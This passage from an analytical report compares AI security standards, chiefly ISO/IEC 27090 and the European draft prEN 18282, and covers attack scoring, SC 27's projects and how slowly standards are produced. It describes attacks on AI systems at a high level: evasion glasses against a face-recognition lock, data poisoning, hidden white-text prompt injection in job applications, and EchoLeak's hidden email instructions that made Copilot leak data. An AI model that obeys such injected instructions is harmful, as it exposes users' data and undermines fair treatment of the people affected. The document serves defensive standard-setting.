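| 25 or more | Beyond high | Up to high |

At 20 points, the attack requires high attack potential, so the lock withstands attackers with moderate potential as long as nobody finds an easier way in. After publication, the attack scores 1, and the lock doesn't even reach the lowest level.

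### Why a learned model fits the method badly

An ordinary product can also drop from 20 points to 1 overnight, when somebody publishes a program that exploits a bug, but its manufacturer can then fix the bug and stop the attack for good. The lock's manufacturer can train the network to recognize these glasses, but an attacker can search for another pattern. SC 42 wrote in 2021 that such malfunctions are built into deep neural networks. Evaluators should therefore expect to find a successful attack on almost every model, and should judge the model by how much effort the next attack takes.

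Evaluators also have to decide what counts as success. An exploit for a bug often works every time, but the glasses may fool the lock only once in five attempts, depending on the light and the angle. If the lock raises an alarm after three failed attempts, the attacker has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting in before the alarm. The five factors don't include a success rate, so two laboratories could reasonably disagree about whether this lock has failed.

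Some attackers need almost no access to the product. In a transfer attack, the attacker could develop the glasses on a free face recognition model and bring them to the lock already finished. His knowledge then scores 0 and his opportunity 1, and the total falls from 20 to 14, one band lower. To score the attack correctly, the evaluators would have to know how well attacks transfer from every free model to this lock.

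A poisoning attack can take place before the product exists. An attacker can put doctored photographs on the web, where the manufacturer later collects its training data, without ever handling the product. The opportunity factor was designed for access to a finished product, and the evaluators receive only the result of the training.

Finally, a certificate applies only to the version that the laboratory examined. This works for a lock whose software changes twice a year. But if the lock keeps learning so that it still recognizes people after a haircut, its weights will have changed within a week, and its score may have changed as well.

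### Working group 3's projects on AI

SC 27's working group 3 knows about these difficulties, and in April 2024 it began preliminary work item 25240, a study of how far ISO/IEC 15408 and ISO/IEC 18045 can apply to AI and where they need additions. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026), sent to the Common Criteria users' forum in March, calls the study an incubator. The experts look at AI-specific threats, security objectives and ways of evaluating them, and compare the terms SC 42 and NIST use. Two standards projects have come out of the study so far, and the group is continuing it to find more.

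ISO/IEC 25959, on attack potential, will contain a scoring table for image recognition based on deep learning, for uses such as face recognition, self-driving cars and video surveillance. Evaluators in other fields may also use it. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2025) asked the editors for a first working draft by 21 November 2025. In March 2026, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026) asked for an updated draft by 12 June, with comments due by the end of July, and invited experts to send more attack scenarios.

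Those scenarios are important because a scoring table is only useful if different laboratories reach similar totals with it. Worked examples of real attacks help evaluators decide, for example, whether an attacker counts as proficient or expert. The project also has a larger editorial team than ISO/IEC 27090 did, with an editor from Japan and six co-editors from Japan, the United States, South Korea and China.

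The working group probably chose image recognition because researchers have attacked it for more than a decade and the group already had a standard on evaluating biometric systems. The choice leaves out language models. A laboratory scoring a prompt injection against an email assistant could borrow the table for images, but the factors would mean different things. An injection takes no special equipment and often little expertise, so most injections would fall in the lowest band.

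ISO/IEC 26160 is broader. ISO/IEC closed the vote on the proposal on 16 November 2025 and registered the project on 3 February 2026. The official scope, as ISO/IEC published it, has two main parts and a possible third:

- Notes on how to apply the assurance requirements of ISO/IEC 15408 to AI. These requirements determine what evidence a manufacturer has to supply and how thoroughly the laboratory examines it. For the lock, a note might explain what documents about the training data the laboratory should ask for.
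- Notes on the work units in ISO/IEC 18045, which are the single steps an evaluator carries out. A note might say how many faces, and in what light, make a sufficient test.
- Possibly a new class of functional requirements for AI, which describe what the product itself must do. One might oblige the lock to refuse entry when the network is unsure.

The examples are invented because the drafts are not public. The third part could make the biggest difference to buyers. Notes make evaluations more consistent, but a manufacturer can use standard terms to promise protection against poisoning or evasion only if the catalogue contains a requirement for it.

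Another preliminary study, item 25543, concerns the definition of a product that evaluators can examine. The Common Criteria assume a product with a clear boundary that a customer installs on its own premises. But many customers use an AI model that runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can change it at any time. The study covers cloud services and AI, among other cases, and may lead to a new definition. In March 2026 the working group extended the study by six months.

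Any new definition can only be added in the next revision of ISO/IEC 15408 and ISO/IEC 18045, because the final votes on the current revision ended on 30 March 2026. In mid-2026 the two AI projects were still working drafts and had yet to reach the committee draft stage or the votes of the national bodies. A manufacturer can already have a product with a neural network evaluated, but the laboratory has to work out for itself how to treat the network.

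### Why Europe wrote its own standard

CEN and CENELEC often adopt ISO/IEC standards unchanged, as CEN did with ISO/IEC 42001. For AI security, however, they wrote their own draft standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), "Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems".

The main reason is Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. This obligation applies to each product. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards that manufacturers can use to show they have met it. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

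ISO/IEC 27090 only gives guidance to organizations, so an authority could not use it to check whether a particular recruitment program is secure enough. DIN's *prEN 18282*, the project's entry in the German catalogue, accordingly describes the European document as support for meeting product regulation, mainly for organizations that put high-risk AI systems on the market.

The two documents also differ in the harm they address. According to Hinson, ISO/IEC 27090 is mostly about damage to the owner of an AI system. The introduction to the European draft mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, which the AI Act protects. For example, if a job applicant tricks a recruitment program, the person harmed most may be a better candidate who didn't get an interview.

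Timing may also have been a factor. The European project began on 2 October 2024, two years before ISO/IEC 27090 came out, so it had no finished international text to adopt.

### What the two texts share

The European draft and ISO/IEC 27090 cover many of the same attacks. The European draft lists data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and "confidentiality attacks", which include membership inference, model inversion and model stealing. It also defines direct and indirect prompt injection. Both documents depend on conventional cybersecurity but exclude it from their scope.

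Some of the resemblance comes from the OWASP AI Exchange, which contributed to both, but the European drafters also took their definition of data poisoning directly from the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27090. They acknowledged the source and said they had changed the wording slightly and added a note. The definition includes tampering with data that a model retrieves while running, such as the documents an assistant looks up to answer a question.

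The added note equates poisoning with "data manipulation" as used in ISO/IEC 19761, a standard for measuring the size of software, where the term means almost any processing of data. Under that definition, even ordinary spreadsheet calculations would count as poisoning. Such mistakes are common in drafts, and one purpose of a public consultation is to find them.

The word "control" has different meanings in ISO/IEC 27001 and the European draft, which could cause trouble for companies that use both. In ISO/IEC 27001 it means any measure that changes a risk, but in the European draft it means only a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack. A company would therefore list an access rule that keeps attackers out of the training data as a control in its Statement of Applicability, but as a measure to "prevent" in its documents for the AI Act.

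### From threat to test

ISO/IEC 27090 has about a page of advice on each attack, whereas the European draft prescribes a process. The manufacturer identifies the circumstances in which customers will use the system, along with its vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then chooses measures, tests them and documents everything. The results feed into the wider risk management that the AI Act requires, so the manufacturer doesn't need a separate risk management system for security.

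For each main type of attack, the draft sorts the measures into five stages. Suppose an applicant hides a list of impressive skills in white text to get a better rank. The recruitment program's manufacturer might plan for this as follows (the measures are invented):

| Stage | Measure |
|---|---|
| Prevent | The program reads only text that a person could see on the page |
| Detect | It compares the visible text with everything in the file and flags differences |
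| Respond | It takes a flagged application out of the ranking and alerts a recruiter |
| Resolve | The manufacturer finds out how the text got through and corrects the program |
| Control | A recruiter reads a random sample of low-ranked applications, so no trick can shut out honest applicants entirely |

ISO/IEC 27090 covers detection and mitigation. The European stages are more specific about the manufacturer's duty to repair the system and limit the damage after a successful attack.

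The clearest difference is that the draft has a whole clause on testing, with separate sections on resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, breaches of confidentiality and combined attacks by a team of testers. It also covers assumptions about what the attacker knows, which can change a result considerably, as they did in Nasr and colleagues' attacks on MELON. Other sections deal with when to test and which results are acceptable.

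According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good enough. These may not be very precise. In the table of contents, the section on acceptance criteria shares a single page with two other sections on testing and the start of the next clause, which is hardly enough space for pass marks for every type of attack and product. The manufacturer probably has to set and justify its own limits, much as Lindmoor decided which risk scores to accept.

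The draft also allows a manufacturer to use an alternative, and justify it in the technical documentation, if a technique is not reasonably attainable for a certain system. A careless company could use this as an excuse for weak protection, but an authority can at least question the written justification. A rigid list of techniques might be worse, because a manufacturer could apply every one and remain open to attackers who adapt.

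An annex to the European standard recommends having an AI management system and including AI in the company's information security management. The annex is informative, so a company can conform to the standard without doing either. A manufacturer with both ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates has much of the necessary organization in place but still has to test each product.

### Where the European draft stands

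The European text, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, has taken longer than planned. In February 2025 van der Veer told OWASP's board that the working group had approved a draft, and that a consultation of the Commission and the EU countries had started on 7 February. The formal enquiry, in which the national standards bodies vote and comment, was due to begin by 27 August 2025, according to the catalogue entry, but began only on 7 May 2026.

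Other standards for the AI Act were also late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that the boards of the two organizations agreed in October 2025 on what they called exceptional measures. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and wanted the standards to be available by the end of 2026.

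The cybersecurity standard will miss that target even on its current schedule, which lists publication on 12 January 2027. DIN (2026) accepted comments from the German public until 15 July 2026, and substantial objections from several countries could delay the text further. Manufacturers get the legal benefit only after the EU cites the published standard in the Official Journal.

Until then, a manufacturer of recruitment software can use ISO/IEC 27090 for ideas and the European draft as a preview of what it will have to document. Makers of AI systems that aren't high-risk can also use the draft. The mail provider, for example, could use the chapter on testing for its spam filter, though it has no legal obligation to.

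### Agents and generative AI among the new projects

The European draft has a section on threats to generative AI, including large language models, but it is about a page long at most and lacks the five stages. Working group 3's scoring table is for images. A standard on the security of agents or generative AI would fill an obvious gap, and would appear in ISO's monthly list of new proposals and projects.

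ISO's *New work items* (2026) for June includes no such project in JTC 1, and neither does ISO's list for August. In June, JTC 1's software engineering committee had just finished voting on a reference model for generative AI tools that help programmers, but the model covers what the tools can do rather than how to secure them. The closest title in August came from ISO's blockchain committee, which is outside JTC 1 and was voting on a governance framework for "managing agent trustworthiness". It is unclear from the title whether "agent" means an AI agent.

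The lists mainly cover subjects that have reached the proposal stage. SC 27 or SC 42 could be studying agents as a preliminary work item, as SC 27 did with AI security in 2022, and such a study would normally not appear on the lists.

During those months, SC 27's working group 4, which wrote ISO/IEC 27090, also proposed guidance on social engineering, meaning attacks that trick people rather than computers. The vote on it closed in August. If the guidance covers fraudulent messages written by chatbots, it could deal with some of the misuse of AI that ISO/IEC 27090 leaves out. The same group proposed guidelines on the security of edge computing, where devices process data close to its source, and working group 3 proposed two further projects on product evaluation.

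SC 42's members had until 15 July to vote on a proposed framework for describing AI systems as objects of conformity assessment, according to ISO's *New work items* (2026) for April. An assessor needs such a description to know whether a certificate for the mail assistant covers only the language model or also its instructions, its tools and the documents it reads. Working group 3 is studying much the same question for the Common Criteria, so the two subcommittees will have to coordinate to avoid different answers.

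The agent projects with target dates are at ITU, outside JTC 1. ITU-T's *Security requirements and guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent* is due in March 2027. ITU-T's *Security guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent data* should follow in the second quarter of 2028, and ITU is coordinating the second project with SC 27 and SC 42. The listed supporters of both projects are all Chinese telecommunications companies and manufacturers, except that the first also lists a Chinese government ministry. SC 27's experts can comment on the data guidelines, but JTC 1's members can't vote on them.

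## The pace of the standard compared with the pace of attacks

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, and the final version of ISO/IEC 27090, which covers it, came out 49 months later. Readers could buy a draft after 31 months, when public comments opened in April 2025.

### Attacks that appeared during the drafting

| Date | Attacks | ISO/IEC 27090 |
|---|---|---|
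| September 2022 | Willison names prompt injection | SC 27 starts the project the same year |
| February 2023 | Kai Greshake and colleagues describe indirect prompt injection | Experts write working drafts |
| June 2025 | The company Aim Security discloses EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's assistant Copilot | Countries vote on the draft international standard |
| October 2025 | Nasr and colleagues break twelve defences, most of them against prompt injection | Experts revise the text after the vote |
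| 2026 | Hu and colleagues plant backdoors in agents that run commands | ISO registers the final draft in March and publishes in October |

The committee did better on prompt injection than one would expect from the 49 months. Both forms of the attack were public more than a year before the vote on the committee draft closed, so the experts had time to include them.

The record on agents is weaker. In the EchoLeak attack, an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot leak a company's data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the attack showed that indirect prompt injection worked against a widely used product. EchoLeak became public nine months before ISO registered the final draft, while countries could still ask for changes. The entry on prompt injection probably covers the basic technique. But if Cowper is right that the final draft left agents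 out, the experts either ran out of time or decided not to cover them.

The technical content was fixed once the final draft was ready in March 2026, so the text was already seven months old when it was published. Under the new rules, SC 27 may wait until October 2031 to review the first edition. If it began a revision only then and took 36 months to reach the final vote, readers in late 2034 would still be using descriptions of attacks from March 2026.

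### What more capable models change

The systems that the standard is meant to protect have changed faster than its text. METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, reported in November 2026 that about half the time, public models can complete tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025, a month before countries began voting on the draft, the figure was about an hour. METR used newer and harder tasks for the later figure, so the 27-fold increase is only approximate.

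Attacks do not necessarily become more dangerous as AI assistants become more capable. A stranger's instruction to forward ten emails can be identical from one year to the next, and a more capable assistant may be better at recognizing it as an attack. Access also matters, since a weak assistant that can send emails from any account is more dangerous than a strong one that can open only one file.

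Longer tasks give attackers more opportunities. Suppose an agent reads 20 web pages during a one-hour task, and one page in 10,000 contains an injection that works on it. The agent has a 0.2% chance of meeting at least one. A task 27 times as long involves 540 pages, and the chance rises to about 5%. Supervision also gets harder, because a person who could check every step of the short task is unlikely to do so for the long one.

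METR's figures therefore suggest that the advice in ISO/IEC 27090 is ageing fastest where it assumes that a person looks at each answer before it has any effect. They don't show that the standard is out of date by a factor of 27.

### How soon others published

| Document | First release | Next release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's ten main risks for applications that use language models | August 2023 | November 2024 | 15 months |
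| NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | January 2024 | March 2025 | 14 months |
| ETSI's AI security standard | April 2025, as a technical specification | January 2026, as a European standard | 9 months |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | October 2026 | None yet | |

The other three organizations had all released a second version before the first edition of ISO/IEC 27090 came out. OWASP also published a separate list for agents in December 2025. In June 2026, the month national bodies received the final draft of ISO/IEC 27090, OWASP released a framework for judging whether a company's oversight of agents keeps up with its use of them, according to *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (Poireault, 2026).

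Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, OWASP urged governments in an open letter to agree quickly on AI security standards and avoid a "Babel of standards". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* reports that OWASP's AI Exchange named ISO/IEC 27090 among the standards on which governments could base their policies. However, no public draft of that standard was available for another 17 months, and no finished text for almost three years.

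### Where the time goes

ISO/IEC 27090 took 31 months to go from the end of the vote on the committee draft to publication. The experts spent 13 of those months dealing with the comments and preparing the next draft, and another eight revising it after the 2025 vote. The two later votes together took at most five and a half months, so halving the voting periods would have saved less than three months. A faster way of handling comments could have saved much more.

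This fits Hinson's account of the process in IsecT's *27000 & 27017 updates "soon-as"* (2026). A committee asks for comments, receives and discusses them, then moves on. Each cycle normally takes six months or more, and six cycles are not unusual, so the whole process can take about three years.

Much of this pace depends on meeting schedules. According to IPEN's *ISO*, a wiki page on privacy standards, SC 27 decides on the progress of its projects at plenary meetings every six months. A group that isn't ready for one meeting may have to wait for the next, as working group 4 did in April 2024.

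An unresolved question can also delay a draft for a long time. The same working group wrote ISO/IEC 27402, on the security of internet-connected devices. IPEN attributes a delay after the standard's second committee draft to a debate about conformance, including whether the requirements applied to the device or to the company that develops it.

SC 27 has to give a reason when it extends a project. At its two plenary meetings in 2024, it gave eight projects nine more months each, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Resolutions 39th SC27 Plenary Apr 2024* (2024) and the October resolutions of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27:

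| Meeting | Project | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| April | ISO/IEC 24760-4, identity management | More technical work |
| April | ISO/IEC 27701, privacy management | ISO's central secretariat had rejected the final draft |
| October | ISO/IEC 27017, cloud security | More technical work and coordination with ITU |
| October | ISO/IEC 27024, government use of security standards | Discussions with ISO's editor about the title and scope |
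| October | ISO/IEC 27103, cybersecurity and existing standards | Change to another type of document |
| October | ISO/IEC 27109, cybersecurity education | More technical work |
| October | ISO/IEC 5181, data provenance | Consensus took longer than expected, and more technical work |
| October | ISO/IEC 27091, AI privacy | "Unforeseen circumstances", since resolved |

Only one of the eight reasons mentions consensus. Four mention technical work, although that wording may sometimes be a polite way to describe a disagreement. Three concern ISO's rules for documents. For example, SC 27 changed the title of ISO/IEC 27024 in April because it wasn't precise enough, and again in October to comply with ISO's rules on the words "family" and "series".

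The rejection of ISO/IEC 27701 led SC 27 to rewrite the standard's scope, at the request of the central secretariat, so that it stood on its own instead of extending ISO/IEC 27001. SC 27 also had to change the standard's title, and the title and number of a related standard for auditors.

ISO/IEC 27090 is not among these projects, so the resolutions show what usually delays SC 27's work but not how much each cause delayed this standard.

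### Hinson's case against the process

Hinson's most detailed criticism is about ISO/IEC 27002, the guide to the 93 controls, which SC 27 began preparing to update in 2026. In IsecT's *Losing faith in ISO27k*, he predicts that the experts will settle nearly all the technical changes within about a year. He expects the editors to increasingly reject new suggestions as out of scope after mid-2027, because each one would need another round of drafting and comments. The remaining years would go to wording, ISO's drafting rules and the objections of national bodies. If the new edition comes out in 2029 or 2030, it would already be two or three years out of date.

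This is a serious charge from somebody who has been involved in these standards for 30 years. He adds that AI makes delay more dangerous, because a model such as Anthropic's Mythos can help attackers find and exploit software flaws within hours or days. That argument is stronger for ISO/IEC 27002, which covers ordinary software, than for ISO/IEC 27090, because an attacker doesn't need a software flaw to disguise spam.

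ISO/IEC 27090 only partly fits Hinson's prediction. Its technical content was seven months old at publication, rather than two or three years, and the experts could still make substantial changes after the 2025 vote. However, the publicly visible changes narrowed the scope. There is no public sign that the experts added an attack at that stage, although EchoLeak was already known. Removing material from a nearly finished text is easier than adding a subject on which 55 countries may want to comment, so Hinson is probably right that late additions are the main thing the process prevents.

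### Do the benefits justify the wait?

One well-supported reply to Hinson is that classes of attack outlast particular exploits. Researchers had described most of the seven attacks in his outline before the project began, and prompt injection got its name during the project's first year. EchoLeak was a new exploit in 2025, but it belonged to a class that researchers had described two years earlier.

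Advice on defences goes out of date faster than descriptions of attacks. A page that recommended one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested could still describe prompt injection correctly but give readers too much confidence in the defence. Advice to limit what an assistant can do should last longer, because the limits work even when the assistant follows a hostile instruction. A slowly revised standard can therefore remain useful if it concentrates on advice about such limits and leaves individual products and filters to other documents.

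Supporters of consensus also argue that broad agreement gives a text authority in contracts and law. There is little evidence either way, since ISO/IEC 27090 is less than two months old. The clearest sign of authority came before publication, when the drafters of the European standard borrowed a definition from the 2025 draft. But they still wrote their own requirements, and ETSI had already published its requirements. Agreement among many countries helps a text gain acceptance, but less so if the people who need rules have already adopted others.

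The third reply is that guides that change quickly can supply material for slower standards, as the AI Exchange did for ISO/IEC 27090. But 32 months passed between van der Veer's slides and the finished standard, and the volunteers could keep changing their guide during that time. Using a guide this way gives a standard a better starting point but doesn't keep it up to date afterwards.

Hinson concedes a good deal to those who defend the slower process. IsecT warns that cutting comment cycles could make standards worse, and so reduce the benefit of everyone using the same one. On ISO27001security, he writes that ISO builds on its standards once they exist, improving the good parts and quietly dropping the worst. This is a fair defence of a first edition with gaps, as long as the second doesn't take another four years.

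### Shorter deadlines

ISO's new limit of 36 months to reach the approval stage, with one possible extension of 12 months, would probably not have sped up ISO/IEC 27090. The subject was still a preliminary item on 19 May 2022, and the full project began later that year. The project reached the approval stage on 12 March 2026, after between 38 and 46 months. SC 27 would have needed the extension but could have kept the same schedule.

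In IsecT's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, Hinson expects other side effects. Committees may publish less polished texts because they have no time to resolve every comment. A country that dislikes a project could raise side issues until the deadline passes and the project lapses. Committees may also avoid new subjects on which agreement is uncertain, and AI security was such a subject in 2022.

A committee can sometimes reset a project's deadline by cancelling the project and restarting it. When it can, missing the deadline mainly means that the committee has to admit it is late. ISO/TC 154's *Cancellation and restart a revision of ISO 7372 with no scope expansion* (2025) records how the ISO committee for trade documents did this with a revision that was still at an early stage on the longest track. Nine more months would not have been enough, so the committee cancelled the project and restarted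 it at the same meeting, with publication planned for October 2028.

Some of ISO's other changes could save more time. According to ISO, a committee's chair can now decide to skip the committee draft without a vote, which suits a project that starts with a nearly complete text. A single new process also allows a document from outside ISO and IEC to be adopted if it fills a recognized gap. Security for agents looks like such a gap, and a text from an established standards body such as ETSI would need less rewriting than a list from OWASP. National bodies would still have to agree to adopt the text.

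### A technical specification first

SC 27 could have published its guidance as a technical specification, which needs only one eight-week vote. Voting on the draft sent to the countries on 16 April 2025 would then have ended in June. With the same eight weeks for publication, the specification could have come out in August 2025, 14 months earlier than the standard did.

A technical specification would have given buyers a less careful text, since the draft still promised advice on "failures" as well as threats until the experts corrected it after the 2025 vote. But it would also have given companies something official to use while SC 27 prepared the full standard. ETSI published a specification first and needed only nine months to turn it into a European standard.

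The choice between a technical report and a technical specification has to come early. ISO/IEC 27103 received nine extra months because SC 27 had to change it from a report to a specification partway through.

### Stable standards and living documents

Hinson proposes separating the parts of the standards that change slowly from those that change quickly. ISO/IEC 27001 would cover only how an organization governs its security, without the list of controls or the Statement of Applicability. ISO/IEC 27002 would become an introduction to a set of smaller standards, which SC 27 could update one at a time.

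Dropping the Statement of Applicability would be a mistake, because it is where customers can look for measures against attacks on AI. Smaller standards are a better idea, but they need coordination. IsecT notes that parallel projects can produce conflicting texts, and ISO/IEC 27090 already overlaps with the draft of ISO/IEC 27091.

ISO/IEC 27090 could go further by describing the classes of attack and referring readers to a free online document for current defences. ISO already does something similar with country codes, which a maintenance agency updates between editions of ISO 3166, but codes are simpler than security advice. If volunteers changed a recommendation overnight, the standard's advice would no longer be what the countries had voted for, and the law firm and its mail provider might disagree about which version applied under their contract.

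Dated versions would solve most of this. SC 27 could refer to a version that its experts check every six months, and a contract could name the version that applied on the day of signing. A guidance standard is a good place to try this because no company can lose a certificate when the advice changes. The main risk is depending on the few people who maintain the online document, some of whom also helped write the standard.

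### ISO's drafting platform and the next edition

ISO is also moving the drafting of standards to an online platform. ISO's *TMB Communiqué No. 83* (2026) reports that 2,270 projects, 47% of all active ones, now use it. Experts in a working group can comment directly on the text between votes instead of waiting for the next formal round. By the end of 2026, every committee with a suitable early-stage project must develop at least one on the platform.

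This reform addresses the right problem, since handling comments took up most of the 31 months. But Hinson expects it to save at most about a third of the time, or roughly a year, and complains in IsecT's post that SC 27 has taken years just to make the switch. That saving would have brought ISO/IEC 27090 out in 2025, still well after the first lists from OWASP and NIST.

The public ISO/IEC catalogue entry for ISO/IEC 27090 ends with the standard's publication on 14 October 2026 and shows no successor or revision under way, which is normal for such a new standard. In the meantime, SC 27 can use ISO's new procedure to answer urgent questions from readers, but those answers may only explain the existing text and can't add an attack to it.

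An amendment could add a section on agents without reopening the rest of the text, but it would still need drafting, comments and votes. SC 27 began an amendment to ISO/IEC 14888-3, on digital signatures, in April 2024 and planned to publish it in May 2026. By October 2024 the committee had widened the scope and moved the target to November 2026. If an amendment on agents started in April 2027 and took the same 31 months, it would come out in November 2029, more than four years after EchoLeak.
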